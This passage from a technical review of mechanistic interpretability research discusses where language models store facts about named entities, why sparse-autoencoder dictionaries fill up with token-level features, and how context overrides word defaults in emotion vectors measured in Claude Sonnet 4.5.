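Another hypothesis was that the first MLPs turn each name into an arbitrary code and later MLPs look up the sport from this code. If so, trained probes should be unable to read the sport until the lookup starts. Instead, their accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1. A weaker version of the hypothesis remains possible, in which the early layers mostly make names distinct but also add some information about the sport.

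The team did find one neuron in layer 5 that is more active on baseball players than on other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.893. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron isn't specific to baseball, since it was also active on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

The team thinks it mostly failed to explain how the five MLPs work. This may be because there is little to explain beyond a large table of memorised entries, since knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help with anyone else's. Two years later, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), and took the opposite approach of constructing MLPs that store chosen facts. But we don't need to know what each neuron does to find out where the basketball feature comes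 from, because the name-only runs already show that the name is enough to produce it.

### Subject enrichment

The athlete study covers one kind of fact in one model. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar process, which they call subject enrichment, for a wider range of facts. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

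To find out what the vector at the subject's last token contains, they multiplied it by the model's output table and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". They then calculated the share of these tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower at the other positions they compared.

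The embeddings explain only part of this. When Geva and colleagues used the raw embedding of each token in the subject, the best token averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. The method is less reliable for early layers, so these numbers may be too low.

To test which parts of the model add the information, they then set the output of one type of block to zero at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLPs in GPT-2 lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. Some of the 88% drop could be general damage, because these MLPs also do work unrelated to facts about the subject.

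The small effect of attention seems to conflict with the athlete study, in which removing either of the first two attention layers was catastrophic. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. The model usually needs an athlete's full name to identify their sport, but the last token alone may bring up many words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

A separate experiment blocked attention from the last position in the prompt to the subject. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%, so the model uses the information at the subject's position. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which specifies the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to build up many facts at "Beats Music" and select the owner later.

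The roles of MLPs and attention differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs to factual recall at the subject's last token. This limits how far the results for GPT-2 and Pythia generalise. However, a fact that attention supplies can still be phrase-default if attention takes it only from the tokens of the name.

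### Token erasure

Token erasure, in which a name's tokens become harder to recover from the vector at its last token, happens at roughly the same stage as subject enrichment. Feucht and colleagues measured it in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using separate linear probes at every layer for the current token, the next token and each of the three preceding tokens. They trained the probes on a general sample of the Pile, so the probes weren't specialised in names.

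The probes were tested on more than 5,000 factual prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Their accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of the subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at other tokens in the same prompts. The same drop occurred at the end of named entities and multi-token words in Wikipedia articles.

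When a subject is a single token, the preceding token is outside the subject, and the probes for Llama-2-7b could still identify it almost every time. This suggests that the model erases information about earlier tokens when it joins them into a unit, not whenever it processes a subject.

Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for finding units in ordinary text. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is

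$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[\,s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big]}{2n+1}$$

The sign $s(t,i)$ is +1 if the token at $t+i$ is inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A sequence therefore scores high if its last token's representation loses information about that token, and the representations across the sequence lose information about the sequence's own tokens but not about earlier text.

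Suppose at "Wars" the probability for "Wars" drops by 0.9 and the probability for "Star" by 0.8, and nothing else changes. The score for "Star Wars" is then (0.9 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.34.

Because of the negative signs, a sequence's score also rises when earlier text becomes easier to read, which affects the highest scores. The top sequence for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia was "Gottsche", which has three tokens and scored 0.685. In a three-token sequence, only four of the seven terms measure erasure inside the sequence, so erasure alone can contribute at most 4/7, or about 0.57. The rest of the score must come from better information about the preceding text.

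Feucht and colleagues scored every possible sequence in 500 Wikipedia articles, divided each article into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap, and listed those that occurred more than once. For Llama-2-7b, this gave about 1,800 sequences, of which 30.6% were multi-token words and 14.3% were named entities, though a name such as "Kuwait" could be counted in both groups. The list included "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic", but also "enn State" and "began operations". It contained only about 1.6% of the multi-token words and entities in the articles.

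For Llama-3-8b, the list was about half as long, and only a few percent of it matched words or entities. Many of its sequences were longer expressions, such as "by per capita income". Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words are split into tokens that need joining. But phrases like "are brownish" suggest that the score also picks up sequences that aren't units.

There is no definitive list of a model's units to check these results against. Erasure is also only indirect evidence of joining, because a linear probe can fail to find a token that the vector still contains in another form. For example, if the model represents "Star" differently once it belongs to "Star Wars", a probe trained on ordinary text may miss it.

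*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that the name can often still be recovered. Given only the vector that represents an entity, without its context, some models could write out the exact name for up to 65% of the entities in the test set. The middle layers gave the best results. The models were Pythia and Phi rather than Llama, so the comparison is indirect.

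The two findings are compatible. If the vector identifies *Star Wars* as a whole, a model that has learned the title can reproduce "Star" from it, even though the vector doesn't record that token separately. We would expect this of a joined unit. But erasure could also be a side effect of adding many facts to the vector, and Feucht and colleagues didn't test whether preventing the erasure would stop the model from recognising the name.

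### "Diana, Princess of Wales"

In longer names, the unit grows as attention brings in more tokens. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, had a model describe its own internal vectors in words. They ran Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the vector at "Wales" after each early layer. They inserted each vector at the same layer into a second prompt, replacing a meaningless "x". This prompt listed three other subjects with a short description of each, so the model continued by describing whatever the inserted vector represented.

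| Layer | Description that the model generated |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

In the first three layers, the description fits "Wales" alone. By layer 5 it fits "Princess of Wales", and at layer 6 it fits the full name. Since the second prompt doesn't mention Diana, the vector from layer 6 must contain enough information to identify her.

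The vector need not contain the whole description, because the layers that run after the insertion can add facts. Once the vector identifies Diana, later layers could supply her marriage to Charles. The same applies to the earlier rows, so the table shows when the vector is enough to identify each unit. That may be before a linear probe could read the facts from the vector.

This is one chosen example, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a set of questions. They compared the generated descriptions with Wikipedia's. The similarity increased over the first five layers and then slowly declined, perhaps because traces of the "x" remained in the layers below the insertion. Rare names scored much lower than popular ones, which fits the idea that the model needs to have learned the name as a unit.

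The intermediate stages can mislead a researcher who measures a feature at only one layer. At layer 2, a "country" feature might be high at "Wales" even though the full name refers to a person. For "Alexander the Great", the early descriptions were of Great Britain and then of the Great Depression, neither of which is in the input. A feature that appears early and then disappears may therefore belong to the last token or to a shorter phrase.

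### Single neurons for famous names

The athlete study found no neurons that detect a whole name and supply all its facts. However, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, called entity cells, that seem to come close to doing this for well-known people and places.

They ran the model on prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After standardising each neuron's activation $z$ against unrelated prompts, they ranked the neurons by

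$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron ranks high if it activates strongly on the name and its activation barely changes with the rest of the prompt. For 99% of the 200 entities, the top-ranked neuron was in layers 0 to 5.

For Barack Obama, multiplying the top neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's score on questions about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while a control score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Yona and colleagues found a similar selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. However, multiplying by −3 removes the neuron's contribution and also adds a large opposite signal, so the score might fall much less if the activation were set to zero.

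They also tested whether activating the neuron is enough to retrieve facts about the entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave "X" an average entity vector, and set the neuron to a value based on its activation for the real name. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With another entity's neuron, this fell to 1.8%. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, so the 63.3% may be somewhat too high.

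One neuron ranked first for most misspellings and variants of "Obama", and another ranked first for "Paris" in several languages. These neurons therefore seem to respond to the entity rather than to one exact sequence of tokens.

But some of these neurons don't distinguish a full name from its last word. Yona and colleagues list one top neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy. These neurons may respond mainly to the last word, and something else in the model has to separate the club from the city. So a stable neuron at the end of a name isn't necessarily phrase-default.

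The results differ from those for Pythia, where removing a neuron had different effects on different facts about Michael Jordan. The models may work differently, since Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects outside Qwen2.5. Yona and colleagues also concentrated on very popular entities, whereas the 1,500 athletes include many less famous people. Repeating the test of nine facts on a celebrity in Qwen2.5 would help explain the difference.

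### Names that need wider context

These experiments are good evidence that models can derive facts from a name without wider context, and in that sense "plays basketball" is phrase-default at "Michael Jordan". The athlete study and *Patchscopes* both used the name alone as input, and in the athlete study, attention after the first two layers contributed little.

They are weaker evidence that context can't change the fact. The Tiger Woods example and "Mr" are both compatible with a basketball player called Michael Jordan, so neither suggests a different person. A harder test would use text that points to someone else with the same name, such as the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan. Nanda and colleagues guess that for shared names, the model either ignores the less famous person or looks up a mixture of facts and later uses context to separate them.

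In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied names that refer to different things in different texts, such as "Georgia", which can be a country or a US state. They took the vector at the last token of each name and checked whether vectors for the same entity formed a separate group. Their score is high when the vectors near an entity's average belong to that entity and all of the entity's vectors are near that average.

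In Llama 2-7B, the overall score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. The vectors for the two Georgias overlapped at layer 0 but were clearly separate by layer 8. Fixed word vectors, which are the same in every text, did much worse. Since the name is the same, the difference must come from the surrounding text, so the model builds the feature "this is a US state" from context at "Georgia".

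However, Sakata and colleagues gave the model every sentence twice in a row and took the vector from the second copy, where attention can reach the whole first copy, including the words that follow the name. In normal text, the model has only the words before "Georgia", which may not be enough to tell which Georgia it is.

The separation may also partly reflect the topic of the sentence. Texts about the US state tend to mention other American places, and a vector that encoded this general topic would differ from one for the country even if the model hadn't identified which Georgia the name refers to. Sakata and colleagues also reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The high score therefore shows that the information is present, but not that it dominates the full vector.

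A direct test would place "Michael Jordan" after passages about basketball, after passages about machine learning, and after only a start marker, then measure the basketball feature at every layer. If the feature is equally high in all three cases, it is phrase-default even for this ambiguous name. If it starts high in all three but falls in later layers after the machine-learning passages, it is context-built. The test should also include athletes who don't share a name with anyone else well known, because a machine-learning passage could lower every sports reading without changing which person the model represents.

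## Learned feature dictionaries that mostly list tokens

Researchers who don't have a particular feature in mind often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which produces a list of features called a dictionary. Many entries in these dictionaries describe the current token. But SAE training favours such entries, so counting them doesn't show how much of a model's information comes from tokens.

### Counting token features in GPT-2 Small

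In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. They classified the first 21 features for layer 8 by hand. Thirteen responded to a single token, such as "told", or to a set of related tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Several others responded to pairs of tokens, such as a number followed by "s", as in "20s".

To check the whole dictionary, they ran every token in the vocabulary on its own and recorded which features activated. At layer 8, 76% of features responded to at least one token. A minority of features did not respond even to the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

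The 76% is more of an upper limit on the share of token-default features than an estimate of it, since context may override a token's default and some of the activations may be too weak to mean much. Dooms and Wilhelm also checked whether the single-token runs predict which tokens activate a feature in longer texts. The token with the strongest response matched for 39% of the responding features (about 30% of all features), and at least one token matched for 66% (about 50% of all features).

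They estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. The two groups must overlap, since the percentages add up to more than 100%.

### Why common tokens fill the dictionary

An SAE learns to minimise its average error over many vectors, and describing common vectors well reduces that error most. Suppose one feature reduces the error by 1 on a token that fills 1% of positions, and another reduces it by 5 in a context that occurs once in 10,000 positions. The token feature lowers the average error by 0.01, while the context feature lowers it by only 0.0005.

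The imbalance in real text is much larger. Dooms and Wilhelm counted short sequences in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found that some occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same kind. When they tested RES-JB on single tokens, its error was lower for more common tokens.

Exact repeats explain only part of this. The vector at the first token is the same in every text that starts with that token, but later vectors also depend on the preceding tokens. The argument therefore holds only if a token's vector stays similar across contexts.

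To test this, Dooms and Wilhelm took the vector at the end of each of 38,000 prompts and compared it with the vectors from single-token runs. In every model and layer they tested, the closest match was the vector from running the prompt's last token alone more than 20% of the time. Random guessing would almost never succeed in Google's Gemma 2B, one of the models tested, because it has about 256,000 tokens to choose from.

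However, a vector can be close to its token's default and still contain context that matters a great deal to the model's predictions. A forum post also titled *Tokenized SAEs* notes that replacing the full vector with one computed from only the last few tokens does not preserve those predictions. The SAE's error measure gives no extra weight to the parts of a vector that affect predictions, so an SAE can neglect them in favour of common tokens.

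### Adding a lookup table for tokens

If an SAE spends many features on describing tokens, a separate table could do that work instead. Dooms and Wilhelm added a learned vector for each token to the SAE's output:

$$f(a_t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(a_t - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat a_t = W_{dec}\, f(a_t) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

$a_t$ is the model's vector at token $t$, $f(a_t)$ gives the feature activations, and $\hat a_t$ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first equation is the same as in an ordinary SAE. In the second, $W_{lookup}(t)$ supplies a default vector for the current token, so the features only have to describe how $a_t$ differs from that default. The lookup table starts with scaled-down vectors from single-token runs, and training then adjusts them.

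In GPT-2 Small, the new SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final error 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features activated strongly on any single token. This share may be lower partly because the new SAEs generally had more dead features, which never activate.

Dooms and Wilhelm also tried Pythia-1.4B, using top-k SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features at each position (here 50). They replaced the model's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose:

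| Increase in loss | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 7.6% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| Top-k with lookup table | 4.5% | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The table helped at every depth. The relative benefit shrank from about 41% at layer 12 to 22% at layer 20, as we would expect if the token matters less in later layers. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap could change with more training.

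To find out whether the remaining features were more interesting, they scored 20 features from several SAEs by hand in a blind study. They rated complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| SAE for GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with lookup table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
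| Top-k | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Top-k with lookup table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Complexity rose in both comparisons, but Dooms and Wilhelm call the results preliminary because the sample is small. RES-JB, which has no lookup table, also scored 1.4 points higher than their own standard SAE, so other differences in training can matter about as much as adding one.

In a larger test, Dooms and Wilhelm truncated the text that activated each feature most strongly to find how many of its last tokens the feature needed. With the lookup table, more features needed at least three tokens, but many still describe short phrases. The early entries in one of these dictionaries include features for "shown that" and "found that", for the second token of a word, and for units of length after a number. Only one early entry has an overall theme, movie storylines. A table of single tokens can't describe common pairs, and Dooms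 and Wilhelm suggest extending it to longer sequences.

### Is the comparison fair?

A reader of the forum post objected that the lookup table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000 features. An ordinary SAE might do just as well with that many extra features.

The authors replied that a tokenized SAE with 8 features per model dimension had a lower error than an ordinary SAE with 64. In GPT-2 Small, that is about 6,000 features plus the lookup table, compared with about 49,000. But both were trained on only 130 million tokens, and the larger SAE was improving slightly faster at the end. A bug had also left the lookup tables untrained in most of their size comparison, though they also showed a corrected version.

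The reader proposed a closer match in size, with 300 million training tokens and one fewer active feature for the tokenized SAE to offset its lookup vector. The authors called this "a completely fair suggestion" and said they would look into training an ordinary SAE with the same number of features. The reader added that even this match would be inexact, because a lookup vector's strength can't vary as an ordinary feature's can. The paper's main GPT-2 SAEs have the same number of ordinary features, so comparing them doesn't address the objection. But the objection is about the method's efficiency and doesn't affect the counts of token features in ordinary SAEs.

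The same discussion shows why removing all token information can go too far. An earlier version of the method removed the single-token directions from the part of the SAE that detects features. A "Golden Gate Bridge" feature normally activates on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when each appears with the right earlier context. Without the token directions, such features tended not to activate directly. They depend on the combination of token and context, which would count as interaction in a grid of tokens and texts. The published method avoids the problem by leaving the detection step unchanged.

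### Readable features from random networks

If token features mostly reflect the SAE's training data, they should also appear when the language model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using several versions of each model:

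| Version | Token embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

The re-randomised versions used random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. This matters because training can change the size of the weights considerably.

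A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. The model then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of examples fitted the description. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by AUROC.

In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with size. The SAEs also reconstructed vectors from trained and random networks roughly equally well. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

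The descriptions can make random features look more meaningful than they are. In a model with trained embeddings and random layers, one feature in layer 24 was active on the word "tasks". Its description refers to responsibilities "often in a professional or organizational context", although its top examples include a text about mitochondria. The random layers had learned nothing about professional contexts, so the description reflects the meaning of the word rather than anything the layers computed.

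### Why random layers preserve tokens

A random network can yield such features because each token still has the same embedding in every text. Random layers then transform that embedding in a fixed way, so different tokens usually end up with different vectors.

Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Let $z$ be a long list of possible features, of which only a few are active at once, and let the matrix $D$ turn this list into a shorter vector $x$, with some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

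$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The list $z$ is unchanged, and only the directions that represent its entries are different. An SAE can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones, so if each entry in $z$ stands for a token, the SAE learns token features again. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries the original embedding forward, although the random attention blocks mix in information from other tokens.

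The control supports this explanation. Its layers were fully trained, but the embedding for "tasks" changed each time the word occurred, and the interpretability scores fell to near chance. Good scores therefore depend more on consistent embeddings than on trained layers.

Heap and colleagues also found that random MLPs can make their input easier to describe with a few features, even when the input has little structure of this kind. They did not determine how much each effect contributes in the Pythia models.

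### Where trained networks differ

To measure how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated its entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0. Entropy rises as the activation spreads more evenly over different tokens.

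Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained network had individual features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. When a feature in a random network was active on many different tokens, its description usually fitted poorly. So SAEs find something in trained models that random ones lack, but an average interpretability score can hide it.

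Entropy is only a rough guide to whether a feature comes from context, and Heap and colleagues don't present it as a direct measure of abstractness. A feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" has a higher entropy than one for "weeks", but both can be token-default. A feature that is active on "table" only in statistical texts has an entropy of 0, although it is context-built. One layer 8 feature from the trained Pythia-6.9B activates most strongly on "Development" in the phrase "Economic Development". It may well depend on the phrase, although its low entropy would make it look like a feature for one word.

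### The dictionary's share and the model's share

A readable feature may therefore reflect little more than which tokens are common in text. The number of such features is also a poor estimate of how much of the model's information comes from tokens, since adding a lookup table can sharply reduce that number without changing the model.

The count also depends on dictionary size. According to the authors' comments in the forum discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, about 25% of the features in their largest ordinary SAE resembled vectors from the lookup table, compared with up to 66% in smaller ones. *Tokenized SAEs* also reports that features in larger SAEs respond to fewer tokens each. Several related words may share one feature in a small SAE but have separate features in a large one.

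Even with a fixed dictionary, counting entries gives token features too much weight. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could have a separate feature for each, but only one would describe the current token at any position. A feature for legal writing might be active throughout a contract. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 token features and 50 context features, and one token feature and four context features are active at a typical position. About 95% of the entries describe tokens, but 80% of the active features describe context. A fairer estimate would also consider the size of each feature's contribution to the vector and whether the model uses it.

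### Rewarding features that last

Other researchers have changed SAE training to encourage features that persist over a passage. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that features tied to single tokens are a fault of the method and don't show that language models lack deeper meaning. Their SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level information and leaves 80% for details. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the vector of high-level features at position $t$ in text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the main part of the added training loss is

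$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

This loss is low when the high-level features at a token resemble those at the previous token more than they resemble those from other texts.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, mainly with exam questions. Probes on the new SAE's features were better than probes on ordinary SAEs' features at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. Reconstruction quality was nearly the same. In Gemma, the average interpretability score was 0.83 for the new SAE and for both ordinary ones. As with the random networks, the score did not reflect a clear difference in what the features describe.

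Some of the improvement is built in, because the loss rewards features that distinguish one text from another. A more informative result is that, when unrelated passages were joined, some high-level features stayed active after the subject changed. This SAE processes each vector separately, so the information must have been in the model's own vectors. The new tokens gave no reason for those features to be active, so this is good evidence that the information came from the earlier context.

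The 20% is a choice by the researchers, so it can't be used to estimate the model's share of context features. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let training decide how long each feature should last. Feature $j$ has a state $h_j$, which combines its previous state with its new activation $a_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

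The SAE learns a separate $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. After ten tokens without a new activation, about 0.1% of the state remains if $\lambda_j = 0.5$, and about 90% if $\lambda_j = 0.99$. In the same two models that Bhalla and colleagues used, the state decayed quickly for most features and slowly for a small number.

Luo and colleagues also checked that ordinary SAE features persist, and found that after a feature activated, the model's vectors stayed aligned with that feature's direction for some time. The alignment faded faster when they joined sentences from different documents, so it depends partly on the document being continuous.

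How long a feature stays active doesn't show whether it comes from the token or its context. "Grid of numbers" may be active for just one token, "table", yet depend on the earlier text. Conversely, a slow feature may come from individual tokens, because this SAE carries its own state from one token to the next. If "violin", "cello" and "orchestra" each activate a token-default music feature, that state can stay high between them. A probe on slow features predicted a text's current subject well, but a running count of each word might do so too.

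### Separating what the context predicts

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) divides each vector into a part that earlier vectors predict and a part that is new. The paper shows mathematically that ordinary SAEs treat the features at different positions as independent, an assumption that doesn't fit language. In the models they studied, combinations of up to 500 earlier vectors could account for as much as 80% of the variance in the current one.

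Their method uses an attention step to construct the predictable part from the earlier text, then applies an ordinary SAE to the remainder. To see what each part captures, they separated the model's vectors into components that change slowly and quickly over a text. They then measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Features in Gemma-2-2B | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
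|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Ordinary SAEs were closer to the fast component. When Lubana and colleagues grouped positions in a story by their SAE features, the groups mostly contained occurrences of the same word, such as "and". Groups based on the predictable part followed the events of the story.

But a feature can be predictable without being built from context. If "and" occurred earlier in the story, its earlier vector can help predict the new one, even for features that come entirely from the token. The attention step can easily find such repeats because the current vector determines which positions it attends to.

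The predictable part may also include whatever all vectors have in common. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained about 65%. A component that is the same at every token would produce such a gap, because it adds to each vector's size but not to the variance across tokens.

### Averaging over a whole response

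Most of these experiments used small models. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the vectors of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, over each whole message and trained an SAE on the averages. Averaging largely cancels out the details of individual tokens but preserves a topic or style that runs through the message.

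In one example, the model incorrectly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The averaged SAE had features for incorrect answers to number puzzles. An ordinary SAE had features for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the mistake. Der and colleagues chose this example because the contrast was clear, so the example doesn't indicate how often ordinary SAEs miss such properties.

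Larger comparisons used 2,000 messages, with a language model as judge. Given only a list of features, the judge had to pick the matching message out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time when the list used each ordinary feature's highest activation in the message, and 73.9% of the time when it used averaged features. When asked which list described a message's general characteristics more completely, the judge chose the averaged features in 87.9% of the comparisons that included them. Token features are therefore useful for recognising a particular text, but they describe it less completely.

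Averaging doesn't guarantee that a feature comes from context either. A message about the brain contains words such as "neuron" and "neurotoxins", and the average of their token-default vectors could activate a neuroscience feature without any context. Researchers could test this by running the model on each token separately, averaging the vectors and giving that average to the SAE. If the neuroscience feature is just as strong, the message's vocabulary is enough to produce it. If the feature for wrong answers depends on how the words fit together, it should disappear in this test.

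## When context overrides a word's default meaning

The word "happy" suggests happiness in almost any text, but "I'm not happy" describes a different emotion. If a happiness feature has a different value at "happy" in that sentence than it usually does, context has changed the default. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such changes in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

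### Making the emotion vectors

The team listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. The team then ran all the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over every token from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $m_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ and $\bar m$ is the average over all the emotions, the first version of the vector is

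$$u_e = m_e - \bar m$$

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions in which the residual stream varied there, enough to explain 50% of the variance. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $Q$, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the final vector is

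$$v_e = u_e - QQ^{\top}u_e$$

The main findings also held without this step. The team usually took its readings at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A vector made this way could still reflect only the default meanings of individual tokens. Stories about fear probably contain words like "trembling" more often than other stories do, so their average would differ even if the model took nothing from context. Removing from the vector the main directions found in neutral text wouldn't prevent this, because neutral text contains few such words. The vectors also responded to prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that had "passed away", but that phrase is sad in most texts, so its default meaning could explain the response.

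### Contrasts across layers

Better evidence comes from pairs of texts that differ in only a word or a number. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the readings in early and late layers:

| What differs | Where they measured | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "feeling" or "not feeling" an emotion | The emotion word | Similar, positive readings | Near zero after "not" |
| "hard" or "good" | The identical next sentence | Little difference | "Happy" higher after "good" |
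| 1000 or 8000 mg of Tylenol | The user's message | No clear difference | "Terrified" higher for 8000 mg |
| Which person the text refers back to | The later reference | Low readings | That person's emotion rises |

In the negation test, the reading at the emotion word was about the same in early layers with and without "not". By the late layers, it had dropped to near zero with "not" but stayed strongly positive without it. So the word has a default reading, which the model removes when the preceding text requires it. At "now", the last word of the user's statement, the readings differed even in early layers. The emotion word's default may hide the effect of "not" in those layers, and "now" has no such default.

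Because "not" is only two words before the emotion word, this test can't separate the effect of a short phrase from that of wider context. The marriage test covers a longer distance. A user writes that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. At "hard" and "good", the early layers differed most, as expected for words with different default meanings. In the sentence about the party, the early layers differed very little, but the late layers still gave a higher "happy" reading after "good".

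The difference peaked at "throwing", a few tokens after the changed word, then was small for the rest of the sentence. It became large again just before the model's reply, so the information was still available to the model even where the difference was small.

In the Tylenol test, the user feels great, reports that the pain is gone, and has taken either 1000 mg or a life-threatening 8000 mg. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the digits "1" and "8", but in late layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose. The dose comes before the drug's name, so the model can't detect an overdose until it processes "Tylenol". The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the reading can't come from emotional words.

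The rise in the "terrified" reading could still come partly from the size of the number, if large quantities make frightening outcomes more likely in general. A researcher could check this with 8000 mg of sugar, which is harmless. If the reading rises for Tylenol but not for sugar, it depends on the combination of dose and drug.

For the last contrast, the team wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions and a later statement mentions both of them again. At a word such as "her", referring to a calm friend, the "calm" reading was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. This is strong evidence that the feature is built from context. "Her" has no default emotion, and a general summary of the preceding words would contain both emotions, so the model has to connect the pronoun with the right person.

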